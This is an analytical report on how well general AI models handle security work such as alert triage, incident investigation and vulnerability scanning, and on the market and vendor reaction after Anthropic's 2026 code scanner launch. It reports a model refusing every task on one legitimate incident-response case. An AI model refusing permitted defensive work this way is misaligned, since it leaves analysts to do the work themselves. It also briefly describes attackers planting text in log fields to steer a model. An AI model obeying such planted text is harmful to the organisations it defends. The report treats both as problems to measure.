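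Companies seem to repair their own code faster than volunteers do. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security to business customers, those customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities, more than three times as many as open-source projects had patched in Anthropic's campaign by November. Anthropic attributes the difference to companies fixing their own code, without coordinating with volunteers. It doesn't say how many findings the customers had to read or how serious the 2,100 flaws were, so readers can't calculate a repair rate from the figure.

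Backlogs are common in companies too. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports Echo's July 2026 survey of more than 80 senior security leaders in the United States. Of these, 37% said the biggest barrier to a safer software supply chain was that they detect more vulnerabilities than they can repair. Only 11% said their next investment would be in more detection or scanning.

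## Evidence on products that protect running systems or look up known flaws

A report about a flaw in source code can wait for days, but a product that guards a running system may have to act before a program has finished starting. It also needs things that reasoning cannot supply, and these differ from job to job:

| Job | What it needs besides reasoning | Basis for judging whether a model could do it |
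|---|---|---|
| Endpoint detection | A sensor on each machine, fast decisions, power to stop programs, data from many customers | Argument for the sensor; tests of examining a machine after an attack |
| Firewall | A place in the path of traffic, decisions in far less than a millisecond | Argument |
| Identity | Control of logins, accurate account records, the same answer every time | Argument |
| Log monitoring and incident investigation | Collected logs, knowledge of the organisation | Benchmarks and field trials |
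| SCA and network scanning | An inventory of software and devices, a current database of flaws | Mostly argument; one indirect comparison |

### Endpoint, firewall and identity products

An endpoint product installs a sensor on each computer. This is a program with high privileges that records which programs start, which files they change and which addresses they contact. A language model receives none of this data unless some software collects it. The product also has to stop ransomware before it encrypts many files. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system that takes 12.7 seconds on average to judge one alert, which is quick for an investigation but slow for stopping a program.

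Vendors also learn from attacks on other customers. A file that is new to one company may already have appeared on thousands of machines elsewhere. Microsoft says it processes more than 100 trillion security signals a day. The figure doesn't show how much the shared data improves detection, but a company running its own model would see only its own events unless it bought outside data.

Blocking activity is riskier than reporting it, because a wrong decision can shut down a payroll server. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 papers, concludes that researchers have built agents that can act, but not yet agents with limited authority or behaviour that can be audited. As with source code, attackers can plant text in a log, for instance in a username, to steer the model that reads it.

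Speed is the main obstacle to replacing a firewall with a general AI model. A one-gigabit connection carrying 1,000-byte packets delivers 125,000 packets a second, so about 1.6 million would arrive in the 12.7 seconds a model takes to process one alert. A model could write or review the firewall's rules, but the firewall would still have to apply them.

An identity product checks a password and a second factor, then issues a signed proof of login that other applications accept. These steps depend on cryptography and accurate records, and the same login should get the same result every time. A model could help review who has which access rights or investigate an odd login, tasks that are closer to log analysis.

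CSIS also expects log analysis, threat hunting and incident response to continue uninterrupted. That is a reasonable expectation about the effect of a code scanner such as Claude Code Security, but not about the effect of general models as a whole. An agent can query a log database much as it searches a code repository, and most tests of models in live defence involve this kind of work.

### Alert triage

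Many larger organisations have a security operations centre (SOC), a team that watches for attacks. Its software collects logs from computers, network devices and applications, and raises an alert when a detection rule matches. Most alerts are triggered by harmless activity. In alert triage, analysts either close an alert or escalate it for further investigation. Closing an alert about a real attack is a worse error than escalating a harmless one, because analysts may never look at the closed alert again.

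Tsegai and colleagues tested this job with the benchmark ALERT-BENCH. They replayed four days of recorded activity, including a multi-stage attack, through Wazuh, an open-source log-monitoring system. An agent received one alert at a time, could search the surrounding logs, and had to close or escalate the alert. The attack had caused 225 of the 1,247 alerts.

The researchers tested five common agent designs, all with GPT-4.1. Every design missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the simplest did best. Having the model check its own decision made the results worse. In one design, the check corrected 25 wrong decisions but changed 132 correct ones to wrong. The agents also tended to treat an empty search result as evidence that nothing was wrong. One agent closed 98.6% of the attack alerts for which its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% of those for which they returned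 at least one.

To address these errors, the researchers built AIDA, in which one agent gathers evidence and proposes a decision, another challenges it, and a third decides. AIDA can close an alert only if it has evidence that the activity was harmless or has searched thoroughly enough. In one case, an account logged in to its mailbox seven times in three minutes, and the investigating agent called this an attack. The challenging agent found no failed logins or outside addresses in the record. This was consistent with a mail program reconnecting, and the deciding agent closed the alert.

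With the same model and search tools, AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts. One agent may be enough for most of the improvement. On a sample of 300 alerts, the investigating agent alone had the same recall as the full three-agent system (92.6%) and used less than a fifth of the tokens. The other two agents mainly reduced false alarms.

However, the test is easier than these results suggest. Two Wazuh rules about failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have achieved 97.8% recall with no false alarms, which is better than AIDA. Nobody would have known this in advance, and on a real website the same rules would also produce alerts for harmless errors, but the test still gives little evidence that AIDA can separate alerts that look alike. AIDA also found 19 of 20 attack alerts in a second, more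 varied attack, though that is a small sample.

Models seem to do better when they don't have to find the evidence themselves. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested models on 135 alerts, each with the relevant network recording. GPT-5 recognised nearly all the false alarms and had high accuracy on the real attacks. But GPT-5 is newer than GPT-4.1, so it's unclear from the two studies how much the supplied evidence helped.

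Real triage also depends on knowledge of the organisation. For example, *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) explains that an alert about a known hostile address needs attention until the company blocks that address, after which analysts can dismiss the same alert. The paper's system derives written triage instructions from analysts' past decisions and accepts only instructions that would have caught every threat in those decisions.

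The researchers tested it on four kinds of alert from a large company's SOC. For each kind, the system learned from 100 alerts and then judged 150 later ones. It caught every threat in three of the later sets but only 80.7% of them in the fourth, which shows that instructions with a perfect record can fail on new alerts. The later sets contained between 5 and 66 real threats, so a perfect score on the smaller ones is weak evidence.

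### Investigating an attack

Investigators must work out how an attacker got in and what happened next. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on this task using eight simulated attacks on a fictional company in Microsoft's cloud. For each of the 589 questions, the agent is given one alert and must find a related fact in 57 log tables. A correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer can earn partial credit if it includes an intermediate step. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.606 and GPT-5.1 averaged 0.582, about twice GPT-4o's 0.293. In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) had reported 56.2% for GPT-5.

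Newer models score much higher on an older exercise. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested agents on a public competition from Splunk, a maker of log-analysis software, with 31 scored questions about a defaced website and a ransomware infection. The agents could search the logs and make a limited number of outside enquiries. The researchers then repeated the test, giving the agents no tools and only the text of the questions.

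| Model | Points with logs and tools | Points from the question alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.9% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.1% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 50.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 54.9% |

Opus 4.8 earned half the points without seeing any logs, probably because it had learned some of the answers in training. The results for Terra and Fable 5 are better evidence of investigative skill, since those models could answer few questions from memory. The questions also guide the investigation, and for 23 of the 31, the agents received the answers to earlier questions. The models were inexpensive to run, with Opus 4.8 making 93 attempts for $28.80, about 31 cents each.

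In a second run, after OpenAI had verified the researchers' account, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 91.4% to 78.8%. The researchers can't attribute the fall to verification, because the date and the provider's systems may also have affected the score. A fall of this size would be a problem for a SOC whatever its cause.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SecRespond*, tested agents on tasks closer to the work that follows a break-in. They attacked ten cloud computers and saved copies of the disks. An agent received one of these copies, along with alerts and scan results from a security product, and had to report what happened and plan the repair. Three models graded the reports against 280 checkpoints written by experts, and their grades agreed closely with a human expert's on a sample.

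Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of the 23 models, with 79.0% for detection and 65.7% for the repair plan. No model found and repaired everything on any of the computers. The plans often removed a malicious file but did not replace stolen passwords or check that the service still worked. Opus 4.7 also refused every attempt on the computer infected by a malicious software package, and its average excludes that computer. If an agent refused during a real attack, analysts would have to do the work themselves.

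The agents found persistence mechanisms that ordinary scanning missed. These are changes, such as scheduled tasks, that let an attacker return after a restart. The agents averaged 58.8% of the points in this category, while a scanner from Alibaba, where several of the researchers work, earned 2.1%. The scanner compares files and settings on a disk with lists of known problems. Giving Opus 4.7 a written investigation procedure raised its score in this category from 68% to 88%. These results are good evidence that agents can take over some expert analysis, but the comparison with the scanner favours the agents because they also had a security product's alerts.

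Tests of malware analysis are less current. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the security company CrowdStrike's records of malware running in an isolated environment. The models correctly answered 23–34% of 609 multiple-choice questions, which required choosing every right option and no wrong ones. They scored 43–53% on questions about written threat reports. These scores are mainly a baseline because the models date from 2025. SentinelOne's *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)* criticises the test for turning defenders' tasks into exams. SentinelOne sells endpoint products, but the criticism is fair because analysts also have to decide what to ask.

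### Searching for attacks without an alert

Models do much worse when nobody tells them where to start. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) gave agents databases of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records and asked them to mark every malicious event. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of five models, found 3.8% of these events on average. To pass, a model had to find at least half of the malicious events for each of the 13 attacker tactics tested, and Opus did so for only 5. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* reports that all 11 models in a larger round also failed.

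This resembles the earlier code-scanning results, in which agents left much of a repository unexamined. A harness that took the agent through the logs systematically might help. The scoring may also exaggerate the failure, because an analyst needs to notice an intrusion but not necessarily mark every event that belongs to it. The researchers derived the correct answers from Sigma rules, a common format for detection rules, so a conventional log product running the same rules could score close to 100%.

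The researchers' company, Simbian, sells AI products for SOCs. In MSSP Alert's *New Simbian benchmark shows cyber defense limits of AI models*, its chief executive, Ambuj Kumar, argues that defence is harder than attack because defenders have only partial traces. According to SecurityBrief, Simbian claims 95% accuracy for its own harness in customers' systems. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the alerts were real attacks. In ALERT-BENCH, for example, a system that closed every alert would be 82% accurate but miss every attack.

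### Trials in working SOCs

Microsoft has published results from a much larger deployment. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) describes an agent that looks for malicious activity that existing alerts missed. The agent starts from an incident, which is a group of related alerts in Microsoft Defender, and collects other events involving the same users and machines. It then forms possible explanations and looks for evidence for and against each one.

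The agent raised new alerts for about 15% of the incidents it investigated. Over 120 days, customers graded 1,088 of these alerts and judged 80.1% correct. The median investigation took 28 minutes and cost $2.04 in tokens. The grades came from 208 of the tens of thousands of organisations where Microsoft had deployed the agent, and customers who grade alerts may not be typical. The trial also has no recall figure. Still, it is direct evidence that a model can find attacks that a leading product's existing detections miss.

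Evidence on how much models help analysts is mixed. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which analysts worked 22–26% faster with a model, though experts were about 26% slower on one response task. It also cites records from a working security operations centre that link model use to about 30% less time per incident. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites a study with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which summaries written entirely by models often left out critical details. Summaries that analysts wrote with a model's help took less effort and were easier to read.

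Analysts may also use a model less than its availability suggests. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes a ten-month study in which 45 analysts sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4, or about seven per analyst per month. They most often wanted help understanding a command. GPT-4 could do far less than current agents, so this is weak evidence about what analysts would delegate now. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports on interviews with 25 SOC practitioners, in which the main concern was that people would rely on models too much.

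### What it would cost to read every event

A company might try to do without detection rules by having a model read every event. The cost depends heavily on volume, so this estimate uses round numbers for a mid-sized company:

- The company has 1,000 laptops and servers, and each records 20,000 events a day, which makes 20 million events.
- An average event takes 200 tokens, so a day's events take 4 billion.
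- A million tokens cost $3.20. Tsegai and colleagues' published figures imply this price, since 33,942 tokens cost them about $0.109.
- A cheap filter of ordinary detection rules passes one event in 20,000, which leaves 1,000 alerts.

Reading every event once would then cost 4,000 × $3.20 = $12,800 a day, or about $4.7 million a year. Sending only the alerts to a model costs far less:

| What the model examines | Number per day | Cost per day |
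|---|---|---|
| Every event | 20 million | $12,800 |
| Alerts, with AIDA | 1,000 | $109 |
| Alerts, with the simplest agent | 1,000 | $16 |
| Incidents, at Microsoft's median cost | 232 | $473 |

The last row uses the highest daily number of incidents that Freitas and Gharib report for an organisation, so most companies would pay less. The figures exclude storage, the filter and people's time.

The price is an average for GPT-4.1's input and output tokens. Reading logs would use mostly input tokens, which usually cost less, but instructions and answers would add to the total. If tokens cost a tenth as much and each machine recorded 2,000 events instead of 20,000, reading every event would cost $128 a day, so cost may not rule out this approach for long.

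Reading every event once would still not be enough, because many attacks are visible only as a combination of events that can each be harmless, such as a login, a new scheduled task and a large upload. The model would need to compare events across machines and days, which would take many more tokens than the estimate allows. Filtering the events first avoids most of this processing, but the model then cannot detect an attack whose events the filter discards. Microsoft's agent reduces this problem by starting from an alert and searching the unfiltered events around it.

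### What agents could replace while the sensors stay

A security operations centre (SOC) pays for sensors and log storage. It also pays for software that helps analysts search logs, automated response procedures, and often an outside service that watches alerts at night. AI agents could replace much of this second group while the sensors stay in place. They can already query logs, gather evidence and write up an investigation, and the best ones do so for a few cents to a few dollars per case.

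General AI models might also write some detection rules. Once a model has written a rule, ordinary software can apply it to every event in a fraction of a second. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a system that turns reports about cloud attacks into candidate rules with 92% precision and 98% recall. In an example from *CTI-REALM* (2026), a Microsoft benchmark for this task, Claude Opus 4.6 researched a Linux attack technique, inspected the available logs and wrote a rule in 11 steps. It scored 0.552, so the rule or the work leading to it had faults.

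An agent can be useful without matching the best analyst. Freitas and Gharib report that organisations never resolve 51% of their incidents, and for these the alternative to an imperfect agent may be no investigation. A company could also use an agent without buying much commercial software. ALERT-BENCH used the open-source products Wazuh and Suricata, and AIDA did about as well with Qwen3.5 9B, a small free model, as with GPT-4.1. Together, these can collect logs, raise alerts and investigate them, although the company would have to maintain the system.

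Managed services are harder to replace than the search tools because customers also pay them to respond at any hour, isolate a machine and take responsibility for the decision. SecRespond's incomplete repair plans and the lack of bounded authority that Nie and colleagues describe are reasons to keep a person in charge of those actions. But these services could need far fewer analysts, and a customer with its own small team might no longer need a managed service for routine triage.

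Existing vendors can respond by adding agents to their own products. Microsoft's agent uses a general model but depends on Defender's events, behavioural records and threat data. A competitor's agent could investigate the same incident only if the customer could export enough of this information. Control over the data may therefore protect a vendor even when its analysis tools are no longer better than its competitors'.

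### SCA and network scanning

Suppose an SCA tool checks a program that uses version 4.2.1 of a library, and an advisory published yesterday says that versions before 4.2.3 are vulnerable. Identifying the flaw requires both the exact version in use and the new advisory. A general model cannot work out either by reasoning alone, and it cannot have learned about an advisory published after its training.

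VulnCheck's count for 2026 averages more than 9,000 new CVEs a month, so a model whose training data ended six months ago would lack about 56,000 CVEs. It could also be wrong about which versions an older flaw affects.

An agent can avoid both problems by reading the program's list of components and querying a current database. It would then replace the comparison software but not the database. This may save little money, because comparing version numbers is already cheap, and ordinary software does it the same way every time. A stored inventory also lets a company check all its programs within minutes of a new advisory, without having an agent reread each repository.

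SecRespond indirectly compares AI models with Alibaba's scanner, which lists installed packages and checks their versions against a CVE database. The scanner earned 50.0% of the detection points for vulnerabilities. The 23 models earned between 37.0% and 86.7%, and 19 of them beat the scanner. However, the models had received another product's vulnerability findings, and the grading also rewarded evidence and an explanation of the cause. The result suggests that models can add to a scanner's list, but doesn't show that they could produce the list from memory. The models did best on a computer attacked through a flaw in the logging library Log4j, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to how well known the flaw is.

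A network scanner must also reach every device, including forgotten ones. An agent inside the network could run a free scanner such as Nmap and interpret the results. It would need permission to probe the network and firm limits on what it sends, since some printers and industrial controllers fail when they receive unexpected traffic.

Models have a clearer advantage in deciding which known flaws matter. A program may include a vulnerable library without calling the vulnerable function, and a model can read the code to check. Cloudflare's code-scanning harness already does something similar for flaws in shared libraries. An SCA customer could use an agent to sort alerts this way while keeping the product that produces them.

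## Market and survey evidence: what investors, vendors and buyers did

When Anthropic announced an AI code scanner in February 2026, investors also sold shares in companies whose products protect running systems. Vendors' financial results and buyer surveys since then give some indication of whether customers are replacing specialised products with general models.

### The launch of Claude Code Security

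Anthropic announced Claude Code Security at 1 p.m. New York time on Friday 20 February, and cybersecurity shares began to fall within minutes, according to Benzinga's *Cybersecurity Stocks Are Cratering On AI Threat* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Code Security* described a limited research preview for customers on two of the company's business plans, with faster access for open-source maintainers. The tool scanned a codebase and suggested patches for a person to approve.

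Anthropic claimed that the tool would catch flaws that rule-based static analysis often misses, such as broken access control. It also said its staff had used Claude Opus 4.6 to find over 500 vulnerabilities in open-source projects. The announcement included no precision figure or comparison with a competing product.

The shares of these companies fell that Friday:

| Company | Main products | Fall on 20 February |
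|---|---|---|
| JFrog | Storing and checking software packages | nearly 25% |
| SailPoint | Identity | 9.4% |
| Okta | Identity | 9.2% |
| Cloudflare | Network | 8.1% |
| CrowdStrike | Endpoint | 8% |
| Zscaler | Network | 5.5% |
| Palo Alto Networks | Network | 1.5% |

Most of these figures come from CTech's *Cyber stocks plunge, but Anthropic’s security tool isn’t a killer app*, and the one for Palo Alto Networks comes from Asianet Newsable's *Why Did CRWD, OKTA, NET, PANW And Other Cyber Security Stocks Fall* (2026). On the Monday, CrowdStrike and Zscaler fell a further 10–11%, Singh reported for Reuters. Tenable, which sells vulnerability scanners, lost 12%, according to B2B News' *Cybersecurity stocks slump on AI fears* (2026). By Tuesday some shares had partly recovered, but CrowdStrike was still down nearly 17% since the announcement.

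Most of these companies don't mainly sell code scanning. JFrog comes closest because it checks the packages companies use to build software, but this is mostly SCA rather than a search for new flaws. *Claude Code Security Causes A SaaS-pocalypse In Cybersecurity*, by the research firm Forrester, measures falls from the day's opening prices. By that measure, GitLab, whose development platform includes code scanners, lost 8.7%, hardly more than Okta's 8.3%. Apart from JFrog, the size of a company's fall had little to do with how much code scanning it sold.

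The companies that CSIS considered most exposed (Veracode, Checkmarx, Snyk and Black Duck) were privately owned, so investors couldn't sell their shares on the stock market. Some investors may have sold shares in other security companies instead.

### What a share price can show

The fall was so fast that the announcement very likely caused it. But almost nobody outside Anthropic could have tested the tool in those few minutes, so the price moves are not evidence of how well the tool found flaws.

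A large fall also doesn't require investors to expect that a product will disappear. In a simple textbook formula, a share is worth next year's payout divided by the difference between the return investors require and the rate at which they expect payouts to grow:

price = payout ÷ (required return − growth)

Suppose investors require 9% a year and expect growth of 5%, a difference of 4 percentage points. If they lower their growth forecast to 4.65%, the difference becomes 4.35 points and the price falls by 8%, as CrowdStrike's did. For a 25% fall, they would have to lower the forecast to about 3.7%. An 8% fall could also mean that investors see an 8% chance of the company becoming worthless and are otherwise as optimistic as before, so it is impossible to tell from the price alone which explanation is right.

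Investors were already nervous about software companies. CSIS notes that Anthropic's earlier release of a plugin for legal work had triggered a sell-off in which the software sector lost about $830 billion in six trading days. Some of the fall in security shares was probably due to this wider fear.

Bank analysts thought investors had confused different products. Barclays told clients that the sell-off "seems incongruent" and that the tool didn't compete with any company its analysts covered, including CrowdStrike and SailPoint. Shrenik Kothari of the investment bank Baird told Reuters the sell-off was "panic-driven, narrative-led", because the tool doesn't detect intrusions or stop attacks in progress. Investment banks often seek business from the companies their analysts cover, which gives the analysts a reason to favour those companies, but Kothari's description of the tool is accurate.

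The best defence of the sell-off is that investors were pricing in what AI laboratories might sell later. Forrester thought the falls in endpoint and identity shares were a mistake, but it expected the laboratories to automate alert triage and detection eventually. CTech called the reaction "Pavlovian" but said a more threatening product could appear within weeks. Agents have since done well in tests of alert triage and incident investigation, so the threat is real for companies whose revenue depends on that work, though smaller for identity companies that control logins.

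### The same companies by late 2026

The two best-documented companies recovered completely. JFrog closed at $37.75 on 20 February and reached a record $101 on 6 November, according to Globes' *JFrog stock jumps to new record after Q3 results* (2026). CrowdStrike closed at $388.60 in February, or $97.15 after adjusting for the four-for-one split it announced in June (CrowdStrike, 2026). Its shares traded near $272 in early December, according to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN's *CRWD云安全ARR破10亿 AI升级驱动增长新周期* (2026).

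| | JFrog | CrowdStrike |
|---|---|---|
| Closing price, 20 February | $37.75 | $97.15 (adjusted for the split) |
| Price in late 2026 | $101 | about $272 |
| Increase | 2.7-fold | 2.8-fold |
| Revenue, latest quarter | $179.2 million | $1.58 billion |
| Revenue growth over a year | 31% | 28% |

JFrog had seemed one of the companies most exposed to Anthropic's tool and CrowdStrike one of the least, yet their shares rose by almost the same factor. The dates used for the two companies differ by about a month, and JFrog's price had jumped 35% in a single day. But JFrog's price was already about twice its February level the day before that jump.

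Revenue is better evidence than share prices because it reflects what customers bought. Rich (2026), in *What JFrog (FROG) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*, reports that JFrog had 112 customers paying more than $1 million a year, up from 71 a year earlier. Contracted future revenue had risen 60%, to $812 million.

JFrog's net dollar retention was 124%, up from 118%. This figure compares what a group of customers pays now with what the same group paid a year earlier, counting those who have left as paying nothing. JFrog (2026) averages it over four quarters, so a sudden change in buying would take time to appear. The figure can also stay high when customers leave. If 100 customers each paid the same amount, and 20 left while the other 80 each paid 55% more, retention would still be 124%.

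JFrog's retention figure covers everything it sells, so it doesn't show whether customers kept its security products. In August JFrog credited its retention to demand for both security and cloud services. Its chief executive, Shlomi Ben Haim, says the company will publish its security results for 2026 at the end of the year. He attributes the growth to coding agents writing more software, all of which customers must store and check. He has an interest in this explanation, but it fits the 60% rise in JFrog's cloud revenue.

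CrowdStrike's growth accelerated during the year. It added $256 million of annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions, in the quarter to April, $333 million in the next quarter and $419 million in the quarter to October. The last figure is 58% more than a year earlier, according to secwatch.observer's *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9B in all-stock deal* (2026), an automated summary of the company's filing.

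CrowdStrike said in its August *Current Report* (2026) that both its gross and net retention had increased. Gross retention leaves out extra purchases, so it would fall if many customers cancelled. Chief executive George Kurtz credited the "Mythos moment", meaning that news of what Anthropic's model could do had convinced companies they needed more security. The accounts can't confirm this explanation, but they rule out a large loss of customers in the first months after the model's launch.

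These results don't rule out that models can do the work. Companies often sign multi-year security contracts, so a buyer who decided in March to drop a product may still be paying for it. Buyers may also have spent more on both models and specialised products because attackers have the same models.

The results also can't show whether code-scanning vendors have done worse than endpoint vendors. JFrog is only partly a code-scanning company, and the four private companies that CSIS named don't have to publish quarterly accounts. Financial evidence is therefore scarcest for static analysis, the category where experiments show models competing most directly.

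### The laboratories' products

Anthropic entered the market late. Google already had CodeMender, which combines its Gemini models with conventional program analysis. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* described Aardvark as "an agentic security researcher", and the company had begun a private trial of it with selected partners in 2025. On 6 March 2026, two weeks after Anthropic's launch, OpenAI released a developed version as Codex Security to business and education customers. Axios' *OpenAI unveils Codex Security to automate code security reviews* (2026) described it as competition for application security vendors and rival laboratories.

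The laboratories use much the same sales arguments as the vendors. In *Codex Security now in research preview*, OpenAI complained that most AI security tools report too many false positives and unimportant flaws, and said its own product would spare customers the work of sorting through them. Independent tests have given less reason to prefer the laboratories' products, since neither Claude Security nor Codex Security found more flaws than a general setup with the same model.

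Anthropic later opened Claude Security, which grew out of the February preview, to all its Enterprise customers. Its announcement, *Claude Security is now in public beta*, told them that "if your organization uses Claude, you can start scanning today", without building an agent or connecting other software. These customers can now try the scanner without choosing a new supplier.

Forrester considers bundling the main threat to specialised vendors. It compares the AI laboratories with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which added security features to cloud and software contracts that customers already had. Forrester argues that a laboratory's scanner doesn't have to be better than a specialised one if it is good enough and included in a subscription the company already pays for. The finance director can then question whether to renew a separate six-figure contract for static analysis.

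The argument is plausible despite poor benchmark results, because a finance director may accept a somewhat worse scanner if it adds little to the bill. But model scans use a lot of computing time, and that costs money. Claude Security was by far the most expensive setup in Semgrep's June test, and costs at that level could quickly use up the savings from cancelling a contract.

Forrester's own historical example is also evidence against its argument. Microsoft included Defender for Endpoint in its business licences years ago, and CrowdStrike, which sells a competing product, has since reached $6.26 billion in annual recurring revenue. Bundling may have taken customers that CrowdStrike would otherwise have won, but it didn't eliminate the specialised product.

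Forrester thinks Anthropic mainly wants companies to trust the code that Claude writes, because distrust of that code limits sales of Claude Code. It doubts that Anthropic wants to dominate application security. If Forrester is right, Anthropic could afford to sell the scanner cheaply. A buyer might still hesitate to let one company's models both write the code and check it for flaws.

By August 2026 OpenAI was selling several security services. Daybreak Blue gives customers general models that refuse fewer defensive tasks. Daybreak Red offers specialised cyber models for authorised attacks, with stricter access checks. Daybreak Defense Factory combines scanning and patching. This range makes it harder to define what counts as replacing a product with a general model, because a company that wants to avoid refusals may need a special version of the model or special access to it.

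### How vendors responded

Several companies whose shares fell in February soon became Anthropic's partners. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne began building Claude Opus 4.7 into their products, as did Microsoft, TrendAI and Wiz. Wiz did so even though Google, which has its own models, had agreed to buy it for $32 billion. Anthropic's *How our partners are putting Opus to work for cybersecurity* (2026) also promotes consultancies such as Accenture, which help customers use the model.

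These partnerships let Anthropic earn money from the growth of specialised products, not only from replacing them. The vendor contributes sensors, data and customers, and pays the laboratory for the model's reasoning. The vendor then depends on a supplier that may also compete with it, but can reduce this risk by supporting models from several laboratories. Some vendors, including Palo Alto Networks, also joined Project Glasswing.

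JFrog built plugins for the AI coding tools that were supposed to threaten it. It worked with Anthropic on one that brings JFrog's package controls into Claude Code, and made another for Cursor. JFrog can sell information about known flaws and malicious code in a library whether a person or an agent chooses the library.

CrowdStrike is bundling products too. Its Falcon Flex licences let customers commit to a total amount and choose which products to spend it on. By July, customers on these licences accounted for $2.29 billion of annual recurring revenue, about 39% of the company's total and twice as much as a year earlier. Flex predates Claude Code Security, so it isn't a response to Anthropic, but it gives customers a similar reason not to sign a separate contract with another vendor.

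Acquisitions extend this approach. In August CrowdStrike agreed to buy technology from XM Cyber that maps the routes an attacker could take through a network. In November it agreed to buy Zscaler for $43.9 billion in shares, which would add a large network security business. At CrowdStrike's early December share price, Zscaler shareholders would receive about $309 in CrowdStrike stock for each share they own, nearly twice Zscaler's closing price on launch day. Regulators still have to approve the deal.

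A buyer willing to pay that much evidently doesn't expect general models to make network security products worthless soon. But the deal also fits Forrester's forecast that niche vendors won't stay independent for long, even though the security market won't shrink.

Executives of security companies dismissed the idea of replacement from the start, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude’s New AI Vulnerability Scanner Sends Cybersecurity Shares Plunging*. Palo Alto Networks' chief executive, Nikesh Arora, had said a few days before the scanner's launch that AI wouldn't replace security products anytime soon. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, cited a response from Claude that the new tool wasn't meant to replace his company's products. A model's statement about a product is weak evidence of what the product can do, though in this case the response was correct.

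Glenn Weinstein, chief executive of the package-management company Cloudsmith, pointed out that most code in running software comes from third parties. This is a good reason to keep SCA, but a model can also scan open-source libraries for new flaws, as Anthropic's campaigns have shown.

Guy Flechter, whose company Sola Security sells an AI platform for security teams, expects models to replace the manual work of connecting endpoint, identity and cloud products. His prediction favours his company, but it fits the tests in which agents investigated incidents using logs that other products had collected.

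### What buyers say in surveys

Surveys of security staff could show whether buyers are ready to replace products, but the results depend heavily on the question asked. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%, New Study Finds* reports on a June 2026 survey by Cobalt. Cobalt sells penetration testing that combines software with human testers, so it benefits if buyers distrust full automation.

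The article describes the figure as the share of organisations that rely entirely on AI automation for testing, which fell from 29% in 2025 to 9% in 2026. Cobalt's page for its *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026) instead describes a 20-point fall in "full automation as a preferred approach", which concerns what staff would prefer rather than what their organisation does. Neither description is a measure of trust in AI tools, and neither shows that the other 91% distrust them, as Bright Defense's *Confidence in Automated Pen Testing Drops to 9%* also points out.

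The other answers make the result look much less negative. In 2026, 47% preferred a mix of automation and human testers, up from 25%. Bright Defense reports that another 44% supported automation for lower-risk systems, though Infosecurity Magazine gives this figure as 47%, perhaps by mistake. The shares of 9%, 47% and 44% add up to 100%, which suggests that respondents chose one of three options. If so, every respondent accepted some automation, and the main change was a move from full automation to a mix.

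Chance is unlikely to explain the change. Cobalt surveyed 455 people in 2026 and about the same number in 2025, and random samples of that size would have margins of error of about 3 and 4 percentage points. A bigger problem is that the two groups may not have been comparable, since a vendor's contacts may not represent buyers in general.

Cobalt also reports that 78% of security teams had experienced false negatives from automated tools. This figure can't show whether automated tools miss more than people do, because a single missed flaw is enough for a team to be counted, and any scanner or human tester will eventually miss something.

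In *The New Standard*, from the competitor Synack, 87% of security leaders express high or complete trust in AI agents' ability to test their systems. This looks like the opposite result, but the same person could trust an agent to test well and still want a human to check its work. Synack sells agents with human oversight, and its article's title says that 64% of firms prefer "human-validated" AI testing. Each company's survey thus supports the kind of service it sells.

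Survey results may also depend on who is asked. In Cobalt's survey, 57% of leaders said that their organisation consistently repairs flaws within its own deadlines, but only 15% of the practitioners doing the work agreed. Leaders might be similarly optimistic about AI agents, in which case a survey of leaders would overstate how well the agents perform.

Buyers don't seem to expect AI to reduce their spending on testing. Cobalt's *Majority of Security Leaders Say Traditional Pentesting Can't Keep Pace* describes a survey of 400 IT and security professionals in North America, which Cobalt paid the research firm Omdia to conduct. BriefGlance's *94% of Security Leaders Demand Human-AI Hybrid Offensive Security* reports that 88% of respondents planned to spend more on offensive security, which includes penetration testing, and 94% thought humans must remain integral to it. But 60% expected analysts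 to move within a year from doing tasks to supervising automated work, which could greatly reduce the number of analysts a company needs.

In a survey by the training organisation SANS, active use of AI in cybersecurity strategy rose from 50% to 78% in a year, according to Journal of Accountancy's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks*. More respondents also reported failures, which is to be expected when more organisations use a technology. "Active use" can mean anything from asking a chatbot about a log entry to replacing a scanner, so the increase is little evidence of which products buyers have given up.

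Many teams may not be ready to handle the findings that AI scanners produce. *AI pentesting in 2026* reports a survey of 158 practitioners who already used AI tools, of whom only 32 (20.3%) had a process for triaging large numbers of AI findings. The sample is small, and Pentest-Tools.com, the testing company that ran the survey, sells tools for validating findings, but the curl and Glasswing records show the same difficulty.

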